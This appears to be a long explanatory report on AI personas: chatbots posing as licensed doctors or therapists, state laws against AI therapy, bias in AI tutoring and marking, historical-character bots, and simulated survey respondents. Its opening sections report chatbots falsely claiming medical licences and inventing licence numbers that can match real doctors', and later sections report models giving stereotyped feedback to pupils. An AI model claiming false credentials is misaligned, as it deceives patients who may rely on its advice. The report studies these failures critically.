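In its reply to Spotlight PA, Kindroid explained that when a character is a physician and a user asks for a licence number, the model produces a plausible one, just as it would invent a patient's history. It has no access to the medical board's register. Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the same filling-in of missing details with the game of twenty questions. An invented number can therefore belong to a real person. The Shapiro Administration's list of press coverage includes a report by the television station WNEP that a bot gave its journalists an actual doctor's licence number. A patient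 who looked up that number would have found a real licence.

### What state laws prohibit

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws differ a good deal, and Rhode Island's does not take effect until January 2027. The table draws mainly on Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) for the newer laws, and on DLA Piper (2025) and a Newsday report for Illinois and Nevada.

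| State | What the law prohibits | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Providing, advertising or offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Signed August 4, 2025 |
| Nevada | AI products that claim to provide mental health treatment | Adopted in 2025 |
| Vermont | AI systems delivering mental health services independently | In force since June 17, 2026 |
| Tennessee | Developing or deploying AI that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional | In force since July 1, 2026 |
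| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional, as an unfair trade practice | In force since July 29, 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by licensed therapists | In force since August 12, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and independent treatment decisions by AI | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Most of these laws restrict the service, whatever the chatbot calls itself. In Illinois, a company can break the law by offering AI therapy even if it labels the service honestly. Tennessee's law instead restricts claims of professional status, so it addresses false professional authority most directly. According to DHInsights, Vermont allows companies to offer AI mental health services as part of a study that a review board has approved, and allows professionals to use AI tools if they first review and approve the services. All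 seven laws concern mental health, so they would probably not cover a chatbot posing as a cardiologist, although Pennsylvania's older licensing law covers medicine in general.

The line between a professional title and a friendly description is hard to draw. Newsday reports that Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, at first avoided calling it a therapist. The company adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches, but later dropped therapy and medical terms. Its website had called the panda "Your empathetic AI counselor", which claims no licence but which some readers could take for a qualification. Earkick's Stephan called parts of the Illinois law "very muddy". Fines can reach $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

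Other states rely on disclosure. Utah lets AI mental health chatbots operate if they identify themselves as software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026). California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). These rules address only part of the problem, because a user may know that Dr. Jenna is software and still believe that some authority has examined and licensed it.

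Another Californian law, AB 489, deals with that belief more directly. State law already prohibited people from using certain terms, letters or phrases to falsely imply that they held a health licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the bill applies those prohibitions to anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality". The word "functionality" matters for personas because a chatbot might claim a licence in conversation, as Emilie did, but not in an advertisement. The rule covers licensed health professions generally, and their licensing boards enforce it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) records that the governor approved the bill on October 11, 2025. It took effect at the start of 2026.

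California also maintains that no chatbot could make the claim truthfully. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) quotes the state's position that only human professionals can hold a licence to practise medicine there.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Several people have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT, and some of the suits describe the advice as unlicensed practice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a suit under California law over advice on a man's mental health treatment. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health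 Advice*, the plaintiff alleges that inaccurate advice delayed care until a massive blood clot reached the lungs.

As reported, these cases concern ChatGPT's advice and its aftermath rather than an assigned persona, so removing a doctor persona would not have prevented the alleged harm. Pennsylvania's complaint, by contrast, alleges a false identity but no injury to a patient. A developer who fixed one of these problems could still have the other.

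### Can a disclaimer undo the claim?

The case for relying on a label starts from the freedom to write fiction. A doctor in a novel can recite a licence number without anyone accusing the novelist of practising medicine. Emilie's description also set a scene in which the user and the psychiatrist both had roles, and a psychiatrist who denied having a licence would spoil it. Kindroid and Replika make similar arguments. In its terms of service, Kindroid describes its products as entertainment and states that they do not offer medical advice.

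A chatbot that stays in role, however, keeps contradicting its disclaimer. The disclaimer is the same in every chat, whether the character is a wizard or a psychiatrist, while the claim to hold a licence answers the user's own question just as they are deciding whether to trust the advice. "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" is also a question about the real world, and a user who asks it may be trying to find out whether the fiction has stopped. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician who directs a research institute at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced disclaimers get through to users, who often bring their symptoms to AI models much as they do to search engines.

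The company's argument about reliance may also be less useful in Pennsylvania than against a patient seeking damages, because the state does not have to show an injury. The company can still argue that a character labelled as fiction does not hold itself out as a doctor. A New York bill would remove part of this defence. Dechert reports that the bill, which the state Senate passed in May 2026, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a non-human system. It was awaiting action in the Assembly in June.

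Neither Pennsylvania's investigation nor Spotlight PA's test can show how many users are actually deceived, because the investigator and the reporter both knew they were talking to software. Xiao and colleagues' model judge rated expert-role answers as deeper but slightly less accurate, which gives some reason for concern. If patients react the same way, an expert role could lead them to trust answers more than they should, even if the chatbot gives no licence number.

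A direct experiment would give everyone the same medical advice and randomly vary whether the chatbot claims a licence and whether the page has a fiction label. Researchers would ask participants who they thought was responsible for the advice and whether they would follow it. Suppose that, without the label, the claim raises the share who believe a licensed professional is answering from 5% to 40%. With the label, a rise from 5% to only 8% would show that the label works, while a rise to 35% would show that it does little to counter the claim. The participants should include people worried about real symptoms, since they may read a disclaimer differently from people who came for a story.

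Developers can change how a character answers questions about its credentials without waiting for that result. The character could step out of its role for that one answer, state that it is software with no licence, and then offer to continue the story. This would interrupt one scene for a role-player. Replika's character gave a similar answer before the reporter told it that it was a doctor, so the remaining task is to make it keep giving that answer after such an instruction.

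## Teacher roles and unequal treatment of pupils

Pupils can't easily tell whether a chatbot tutor chosen by their school treats them fairly, because each pupil normally sees only their own feedback. A model treats pupils unequally if it gives different teaching or marks for the same work when only the description of the pupil has changed. A teacher may type that description into the prompt. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) points out that software connected to a school's records could also supply it without the teacher's involvement.

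### Adapting to a pupil or stereotyping one

Some differences in treatment are justified. Suppose two pupils ask a chatbot tutor how vaccines work, and it answers both in short sentences and common words. The simpler wording is justified for the first pupil, who has a reading difficulty that the school measured with a reading test, but not for the second, who has no such record and got simpler text because of their name.

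Unlike the pupil's name, the reading test is evidence about this pupil and about the skill that the text requires. Even if pupils with that name read slightly worse on average, a guess based on the name would be wrong for many of them. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* that pupils learn best at a particular level of difficulty, so a text that is too easy can hold them back, as can one that is too hard.

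However, a pupil's measured difficulty doesn't justify every change. It is a reason to explain antibodies in plainer words, but not to leave antibodies out or to expect a weaker argument in the pupil's essay. Marking allows less room for adaptation than teaching does. If the marks are for the quality of an argument, the same essay should get the same mark whoever wrote it.

Extra kindness can also be unequal treatment. Research cited by Tan and colleagues found that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to overpraise minority pupils' work and hold back criticism for fear of appearing racist.

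### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test for unequal treatment keeps the essays the same and changes only the pupil each is attributed to. Comparing two groups' average marks isn't enough to show unequal treatment, because the groups wrote different essays.

Researchers start with real essays and a prompt that sets the role, the task and the marking guide. They write several versions of the prompt that differ only in a sentence such as "The student is female" or "The student is male", and usually one version with no description. The model marks every essay under every version. Researchers should start a new session for each mark, because *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier marking in the same session can bias later marks. For each essay, they then subtract the mark under one version from the mark under another, and average the differences across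 essays. They should also run one version twice to measure how much marks vary under the same prompt.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), a study of advice rather than teaching, combined two ages, two genders and two nationalities in its descriptions to make eight versions of each request.

In an invented example, a model marks 100 essays out of 10, with and without the sentence "The student is an English language learner". With the sentence, 35 essays lose a point, 10 gain a point and 55 keep the same mark, so the average loss is 0.25 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.63, which gives a standard error of 0.63/√100 = 0.063. The 95% interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or 0.13 to 0.37 points. The sentence therefore lowers marks slightly on average.

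Now suppose that marking the essays twice without the label changes 20 marks, ten up and ten down. The model is then inconsistent as well as biased. A pupil who misses a pass by one point can't know whether inconsistency or bias was responsible, but only the bias pushes marks down for one group.

### Feedback on identical essays

Tan and colleagues applied this design to written feedback. They told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Then they looked for words that were significantly more common in the feedback with one description of the pupil than with another. The table gives some examples.

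| Description | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | No description | spelling, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability | No description | easier, shorter, let's | analysis, argument, reasoning |
| Black | White | powerful, excellent, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, respectful | data, detail, claim |
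| Unmotivated | Motivated | great, love, interesting | academic, nuanced, strengthen |

Some comments were openly stereotyped. GPT-4o advised a supposedly Asian pupil to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Even a relevant fact about a pupil can lead to the wrong adaptation. For pupils labelled as having a learning disability, the models used simpler language, which may help some of them, but also told the pupils to write shorter and simpler sentences. The label didn't specify that the disability affected reading or writing.

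To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 most distinctive words for each label and calculated their share of the feedback, after removing common words and words about the essay topic. Labelling the pupil an English learner raised the share of words from that list by 3.8 percentage points, from 4.9% when the pupil was not described. The "Black" label raised the share of words from its list by 1.9 points, from 1.0%. Describing the pupil as white also raised the share of words from the "Black" list, by 0.4 points, which suggests that mentioning race at all brings out some of this vocabulary.

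These increases are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose the words because they were more common with the label, then counted them in the same feedback, so an increase was almost certain. A separate test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily avoided this problem, and its effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. Word counts also can't show whether pupils learn less, and a language learner may need comments on tenses. But the essays were identical, so the label, not the pupil's mistakes, must have shifted the feedback from argument to grammar.

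*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested six models, including the more recent GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 essays by pupils. The prompt named the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. The researchers compared the feedback using embedding distances, the measure used for the conversations between Alex and Blake in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*. John's and Emily's feedback differed significantly in three models, with a small effect for GPT-5 mini (0.20 standard deviations), a medium effect for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and a large effect for Llama 3 8B (1.19). Gemini and two DeepSeek models showed no significant difference. Because the type of school changed along with the name and pronoun, gender may not explain all of the effect.

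In another test, the researchers swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as "cowboys" for "cowgirls". All six models' feedback shifted significantly when male words became female, but not when female words became male. Some change is expected because feedback can quote the essay, but that wouldn't explain why the shift went only one way.

To check for random variation, the researchers had GPT-5 mini comment twice on the same unaltered essays. The average distance between the two comments was 0.161, the same as after the researchers had shuffled the comments. Two comments on one essay should be more alike than comments on different essays, so the analysis may not have used the pairing properly.

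The two studies also differ on how models address girls. Du and colleagues report more controlling feedback ("you must") for female writers and more feedback that supports choice ("you could explore") for male writers. In *Marked Pedagogies*, the tentative words "consider" and "may" were more common for girls. A school therefore can't assume that bias in one product will run in the same direction in another.

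### Guessing how hard a lesson should be

Weissburg and colleagues studied the difficulty of models' explanations rather than their feedback. They told nine models to teach a subject to a student with one of 27 characteristics, such as "female" or "low-income". The model either chose one of three to five ready-made explanations of different difficulty or wrote its own. Software rated the written explanations by US school grade.

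The results followed stereotypes in some cases and reversed them in others. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for physically disabled students than for able-bodied students, but wrote easier explanations for them. It explained exchange rates to a low-income student with apples and oranges, but treated a high-income student as someone who might be involved in international business. The models often answered a Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English.

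The prompt called for an explanation suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge, but gave no information about either. That was close to an instruction to guess both from the student's group. A test closer to the example of the two pupils learning about vaccines would add a reading score to the prompt and measure whether the student's group still affected the explanation.

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* summarises the differences with two scores. Let F be the average level that a model gives to one characteristic, such as "female". The researchers standardise it within its group of characteristics:

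Z = (F − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Mean Absolute Bias is the average size of Z, ignoring its sign. Maximum Difference Bias is the highest Z minus the lowest. Because Z is divided by the standard deviation, neither measure shows the size of the gap in grade levels, which is what a school would most want to know. A model that teaches two kinds of student at grade levels 10.0 and 10.1 gets Z scores of −1 and +1, and so does a model that teaches them at levels 8 and 12. Both have a Mean Absolute Bias of 1 and a Maximum Difference Bias of 2. The paper's finding that leading models are similarly biased therefore doesn't show that their gaps are similar in size, or large enough to matter.

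Models told to play the student instead of the teacher showed broadly similar patterns, so the description of the student seems to matter more than the teacher role.

### Names in behaviour plans

Teachers also use AI to write plans for individual pupils. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit, rated AI teacher assistants a "moderate risk" after assessing products from Google, Khan Academy, Curipod and MagicSchool. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes one of the tests. Researchers asked the Google and MagicSchool tools to write a plan for a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same request 50 times with names typical of white pupils and 50 times with names typical of Black pupils.

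The plans for pupils with Black-sounding names were more punitive overall, though Chalkbeat's article doesn't give the size of the difference. For Annie, Google's Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, while for Lakeesha it recommended "immediate" ones. Neither plan looks unfair by itself, so a teacher who carefully checks each plan could still miss the pattern. Both companies told Chalkbeat they couldn't reproduce the findings, but Google switched off the shortcut for these plans while it did more testing.

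Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use the tools for behaviour plans or special education plans, which require information from many sources over a long time. For other tasks, it encourages teachers to describe pupils' learning needs. MagicSchool tells users to leave out names. Teachers can follow both pieces of advice because they can usually describe the learning needs relevant to a lesson without naming the pupil.

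Removing names and labels doesn't guarantee fair marks, because models also react to writing style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays and rewrote each one three times, once in informal language, once with grammar mistakes and once with non-native phrasing. They told two models to mark only the content. Llama 3.3 70B still took an average of 1.90 points out of 10 off the informal essays and 1.35 off the non-native ones. Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20 and 0.90. In mathematics and programming, the penalties were close to zero. This isn't unequal treatment in the strict sense, because the work itself changed, and an informal essay may make its argument less precisely. But much of the penalty would fall on pupils writing in a second language.

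### Do teacher roles improve teaching?

The best argument for a teacher role is that it gives the model a suitable manner. A model without a role tends to answer the question, whereas a teacher might give a hint, check the pupil's understanding and encourage another attempt. Early studies cited by Tan and colleagues found that feedback from language models increased pupils' engagement, motivation and effort in revising, but these findings don't show that the words "You are a teacher" contributed to the benefits. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies, warn that a teacher role may also make a model more authoritative. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, expert roles made answers less clear, which would be a serious drawback in a tutor.

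*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well 14 models play a teacher. Each of its 2,636 questions describes a situation with a student and asks the model to select all the good responses. The bad responses show incompetence, offensiveness or laziness. An answer scores 1 if it contains exactly the good responses, 0.5 if it contains only some of them, and 0 if it includes a bad one. A model's overall score is the average across questions.

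The averages ranged from 0.56 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.77 for Claude 3.7. Models chose a bad response most often when a student needed emotional support (44.7% of the time) and least often when recommending personalised learning materials (24.4%). Incompetence was the most common fault.

Jiang and colleagues call their measure a "Role-playing Fidelity Score", but it measures good teaching rather than resemblance to real teachers. The three faults come from a 1991 study of what college students disliked about their teachers' behaviour, so a realistic simulation would sometimes show them. The score therefore suits a service persona better than a simulation. The test also lacks a no-persona baseline, and it has models choose a response from a list, which is easier than producing a good one in a conversation.

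A better experiment would repeat the counterfactual test with and without the teacher role. If the gap in marks between two descriptions of a pupil were 0.25 points with the role and 0.20 without it, the role would account for only 0.05 points of the gap. The experiment could also measure whether pupils learned more with the role.

### Historical characters in class

Some teachers use chatbots that play people from the past. The Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025) describes how students at Lingnan University in Hong Kong could question simulated versions of the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen and his critic Gu Hongming. Students learn from these characters, so the answers have to be historically accurate as well as convincing.

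Staying in character can get in the way of that. In January 2025, a user asked an Anne Frank chatbot made by the education company SchoolAI who had killed her. It replied that she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then changed the subject to building a better future. The reply was not plainly false, but it left out the Nazis. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains that the model was prompted to keep its answers short, stay in character and focus on the lesson's theme. A historian quoted by Futurism said that the chatbot "violates every premise of Holocaust-education".

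SchoolAI changed the prompt so that its characters address hard questions directly and add historical notes out of character. This fixes the omission, but in the company's example of an improved answer, Anne Frank still reflects on her own death, which no historical source could record. Teachers who used the characters told SchoolAI that pupils loved the interaction and that the answers were "mostly accurate", though some wanted more detail and direct citations.

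Giving a model historical documents to consult reduces its errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Speaking with the Past*, DaCosta (2025) used GPT-4o and historical sources to build a character based on the surgeon Joseph Lister. The character captured Lister's voice well but sometimes embellished its answers or strayed from his period. A convincing voice may make such errors harder for pupils to notice.

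Some educators worry that pupils will spend less time with original sources, according to EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024). In an earlier experiment described by DaCosta, people who talked to a simulated Leonardo da Vinci and also read a journal scored higher on learning and motivation than people who did only one of these. Those who did both may have spent longer on the material, which could explain part of the gain.

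*If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes an experiment with a museum chatbot. The designers couldn't trust the chatbot's facts, but tight restrictions made it less engaging. They had more success when they gave it *Pelle the Conqueror*, a historical novel about workers' struggles, and had it play the main character. Because Pelle is fictional, invented details about his life don't misrepresent a real person, but they could still give visitors a false idea of how workers lived.

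## Personas as survey respondents: matching groups and their variety

To simulate a survey with personas, researchers take facts such as age, race, education and political party from each respondent in a real survey. They write a persona from each set of facts, give it to the model with a survey question, and record the model's answer or the probability it assigns to each option. Argyle and colleagues named the set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. Researchers then compare the distributions of simulated and real answers.

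Taking the personas from a real survey helps correct for the fact that some kinds of people write much more of the internet than others. If B is a backstory and V is a vote,

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

The survey provides P(B), the share of people with each backstory, and the model provides P(V | B), the probability of a vote given that backstory. Suppose 40% of voters are rural, but rural people wrote only 10% of the training text. If the model gives a candidate 70% among rural personas and 40% among urban ones, the estimate is 52% with the survey's mix and would be 43% with the training text's mix. Using the survey's mix doesn't help if the model is wrong about how rural people vote.

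### The case for silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues define algorithmic fidelity as how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. They propose four criteria for it but set no numerical thresholds. People should be unable to tell simulated answers from real ones. They should also be able to infer the persona's main traits from its answers. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Finally, the answers should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

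In one study, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged its lists alongside lists by real partisans. The judges thought a human had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human ones. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human ones, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

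In another study, GPT-3 completed the sentence "In [year], I voted for" when prompted with backstories taken from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Its completions gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012 (40.4% among the real respondents), and Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016 (47.7%) and 47.2% in 2020 (41.2%). The completion matched the respondent's own vote in 85% to 89% of cases. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result.

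These backstories included party and ideology, which often predict how a person votes. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, but only 74% to 82% of weak ones. For independents who leaned toward neither party, it matched 53% to 62%, not much better than chance.

The most demanding study examined relationships between answers by giving GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and having it predict the twelfth. The researchers measured these relationships with Cramér's V, which rates the association between two sets of categories from 0 to 1. On average, the associations in the simulated data were only 0.026 weaker than those in the human data, but larger errors in opposite directions could have canceled out. Each association was also between a simulated answer and a real one from the prompt, so the study does not show that twelve simulated answers would fit together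 as one person's do.

The word-list study cost $29 to run on GPT-3. Argyle and colleagues suggest using silicon samples to test question wording and find relationships worth studying before paying for human participants. They limit this suggestion to models that have already shown fidelity on the topic and groups in question.

### Four things a simulation can match

A simulation can match the overall average, the average of each subgroup, the spread of answers within a subgroup, and the correlations between answers to different questions. Matching the overall average is only weak evidence that it matches the rest.

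In an invented survey, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans rate a carbon tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Among the real Democrats, 10 choose 1, 10 choose 2, 20 choose 3, 30 choose 4 and 30 choose 5. The real Republicans are the mirror image. Among the simulated Democrats, 60 choose 4 and 40 choose 5, and the simulated Republicans are the mirror image. The real and simulated respondents also rate a gun law. In each group, the same number of respondents choose each rating as for the tax, but a respondent's rating of one policy is unrelated to their rating of the other.

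| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Democrats' average | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Republicans' average | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 1.28 | 0.49 |
| Correlation between the tax and the gun law | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The simulation gets the overall average exactly right but misrepresents how much Republicans differ from one another and how closely people's views on different issues are linked. One in five real Republicans rates the tax 4 or 5, but no simulated Republican does, so a campaign using it to look for Republican supporters would conclude there were none. Someone who knew a simulated person's view on guns could also nearly always guess their view on the tax, which isn't true of the real people.

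Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes a less extreme case. Simulated answers were about 4 percentage points off on Trump's approval rating, but more than 10 points off within subgroups. Verasight runs surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

### Whose opinions the models reflect

A persona has to override the opinions a model expresses by default. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured these defaults in nine models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs released between 2020 and 2022. They asked the models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared the responses with those of 60 US groups.

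For a question with N ordered options, they scored the match between two distributions as

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks the fourth is three steps away and scores 0.

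Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, scored 0.72 for similarity to liberals and 0.66 for similarity to very conservative people, while the older davinci, which was not, scored 0.77 for both. The newer model typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers were nearly unanimous in approving of Joe Biden. All the models were poor matches for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

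Santurkar and colleagues then used prompts to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three kinds of prompt and counted only the best one for each question, which favours the personas. Most models moved closer to the group, but only modestly. The gains were similar for most groups, so a group that a model matched poorly without a persona was still at a disadvantage with one.

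### Too little variation and unstable results

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the personas of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 election surveys. For each persona, the model rated feelings towards groups such as Muslims or the Democratic Party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

All 11 simulated average ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and their order was mostly right. But that is a lenient test, because people's ratings vary widely. Within parties, the simulated averages were too extreme, often by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did.

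Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions of a kind political scientists often use, which estimate how each characteristic relates to a rating when the others are held constant. In 48% of cases, the estimate from simulated respondents differed significantly from the human one. About a third of those estimates had the opposite sign, so a researcher would have concluded, for example, that a characteristic was associated with warmer feelings towards a group when the human data showed colder ones.

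Too little variation can also lead researchers to survey too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to survey for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. The answer was 129 using the human data but only 16 using the simulated data, because the simulated rise was larger (12.5 points against 7.8) and the simulated answers varied half as much. If the human figures are right, a study with 16 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the rise.

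The wording of the persona mattered too. A prompt with only the political facts did about as well as the full one, but leaving those facts out greatly increased errors about politically charged groups. Changing "You are" to "I am" reduced the exaggerated hostility but made the ratings less accurate overall. Bisbee and colleagues note that people also exaggerate political divisions when asked to estimate what others think, and "You are" may lead the model to do something similar.

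The same prompt also gave different results before and after OpenAI updated the model in June 2023. Bisbee and colleagues found that ratings near 0 in April had risen to about 19 on average by July, while ratings near 100 had fallen to about 94. A researcher who started in April and finished in July could have mistaken the effect of the update for a change in public opinion.

### Misportrayal and flattening

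*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and two small open models. Most of the questions required free-text answers, such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?"

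Misportrayal occurs when a persona's answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say about themselves. Wang and colleagues trace it to the training text, which rarely states who wrote it, and a passage that mentions blind people may well be by a sighted person. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border, although a blind person would have no particular reason to bring up sight in answering that question.

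To measure misportrayal, the researchers had members of each group answer for themselves and had outsiders answer as if they belonged to it. They then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders', using six measures on four models. On the question about what life is like, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern remained for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and also appeared for women and Generation Z. It did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

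All four models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. As non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they". (A set of simulated patients who all describe chest pain in the same way would have a similar fault.)

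Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to a training objective that rewards the most likely text, and predict that newer models trained the same way will have the same problem. This explanation is incomplete. If 70% of people in the training text hold one view and 30% another, a model minimises the usual training loss by predicting 70% and 30%, not by always choosing the majority view. Later training to follow instructions and please users is a more likely cause of much of the flattening, and all four models had some later training. The very narrow answers that Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003 also suggest this.

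Two simple remedies helped only partly. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, made GPT-4's answers more varied, but they turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as human answers. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of group members, though names helped less for white personas. Names may help because authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does.

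The harm depends on how researchers use the answers. Wang and colleagues object most to replacing people on questions about their own lives, where only a member of the group can give a true answer. They are more open to using models in pilot studies and on topics that would distress participants. Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas don't need demographic labels, because personas built from random hobbies and habits produced at least as much variety.

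### Do personas help newer models?

The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2023. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) ran GPT 5.4 in a fast mode and a slow mode and still found meaningful differences from human samples in both.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether personas add anything over a no-persona baseline. They used 31 questions and the US respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, which gave them more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Each persona included up to eight facts, such as age, education, income and religion. They tested two small models, Llama 2 13B, from 2023, and Qwen3-4B.

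Llama's answers matched the respondent's own 36.6% of the time with a persona and 37.0% without one. Qwen's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 39.8% with a persona. Neither change was significant. Random guessing would be right 27.3% of the time. The abstract's statement that personas significantly degrade performance "in many cases" is hard to reconcile with these averages.

Accuracy changed more in some small subgroups than it did on average. For people who had never had a job, Llama's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.6% with personas. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can shift errors onto underrepresented groups. But they made 184 subgroup comparisons between personas and the baseline, and only six were significant even at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce about 18. Accuracy also rose slightly for some larger disadvantaged groups, with Qwen's going from 35.2% to 36.8%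 for Black respondents and from 36.9% to 38.5% for those on low incomes. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these personas did little for these models, but weak evidence that they harmed particular groups.

The personas also left out party and ideology, which had mattered most in Bisbee and colleagues' study. The experiment compared each answer with one person's answer, so it did not test whether a group's answers had the right distribution.

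### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models' answers with people's answers to 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The models reproduced overall distributions fairly well, especially when the prompt asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer. On the US questions, the gap from the human distribution (0 is identical, 1 is completely different) was 0.01 to 0.02 when the prompt asked for probabilities and 0.06 to 0.09 when it asked for single answers. A researcher who wants to know how a group's opinions are distributed may therefore do better to ask for the distribution than to simulate members one at a time. But small models can handle this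 format poorly. On the World Values Survey, 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were unusable.

Subgroups were another matter. Chen and colleagues used eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

In the invented carbon tax survey, party explains 18% of the variation in real people's answers and 89% in the simulated answers. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. On whether men should work while women look after the home, the figures are about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

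A company that relied on these answers could target the wrong customers. Sonnet 4.6 misidentified the group with the most extreme opinion in 50% of US cases and 72% of international ones. Its answers on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people differed by 74 percentage points between education levels, while the real gap was under 5. Larger models did no better. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers on the US questions, far more than rerunning the same prompt did.

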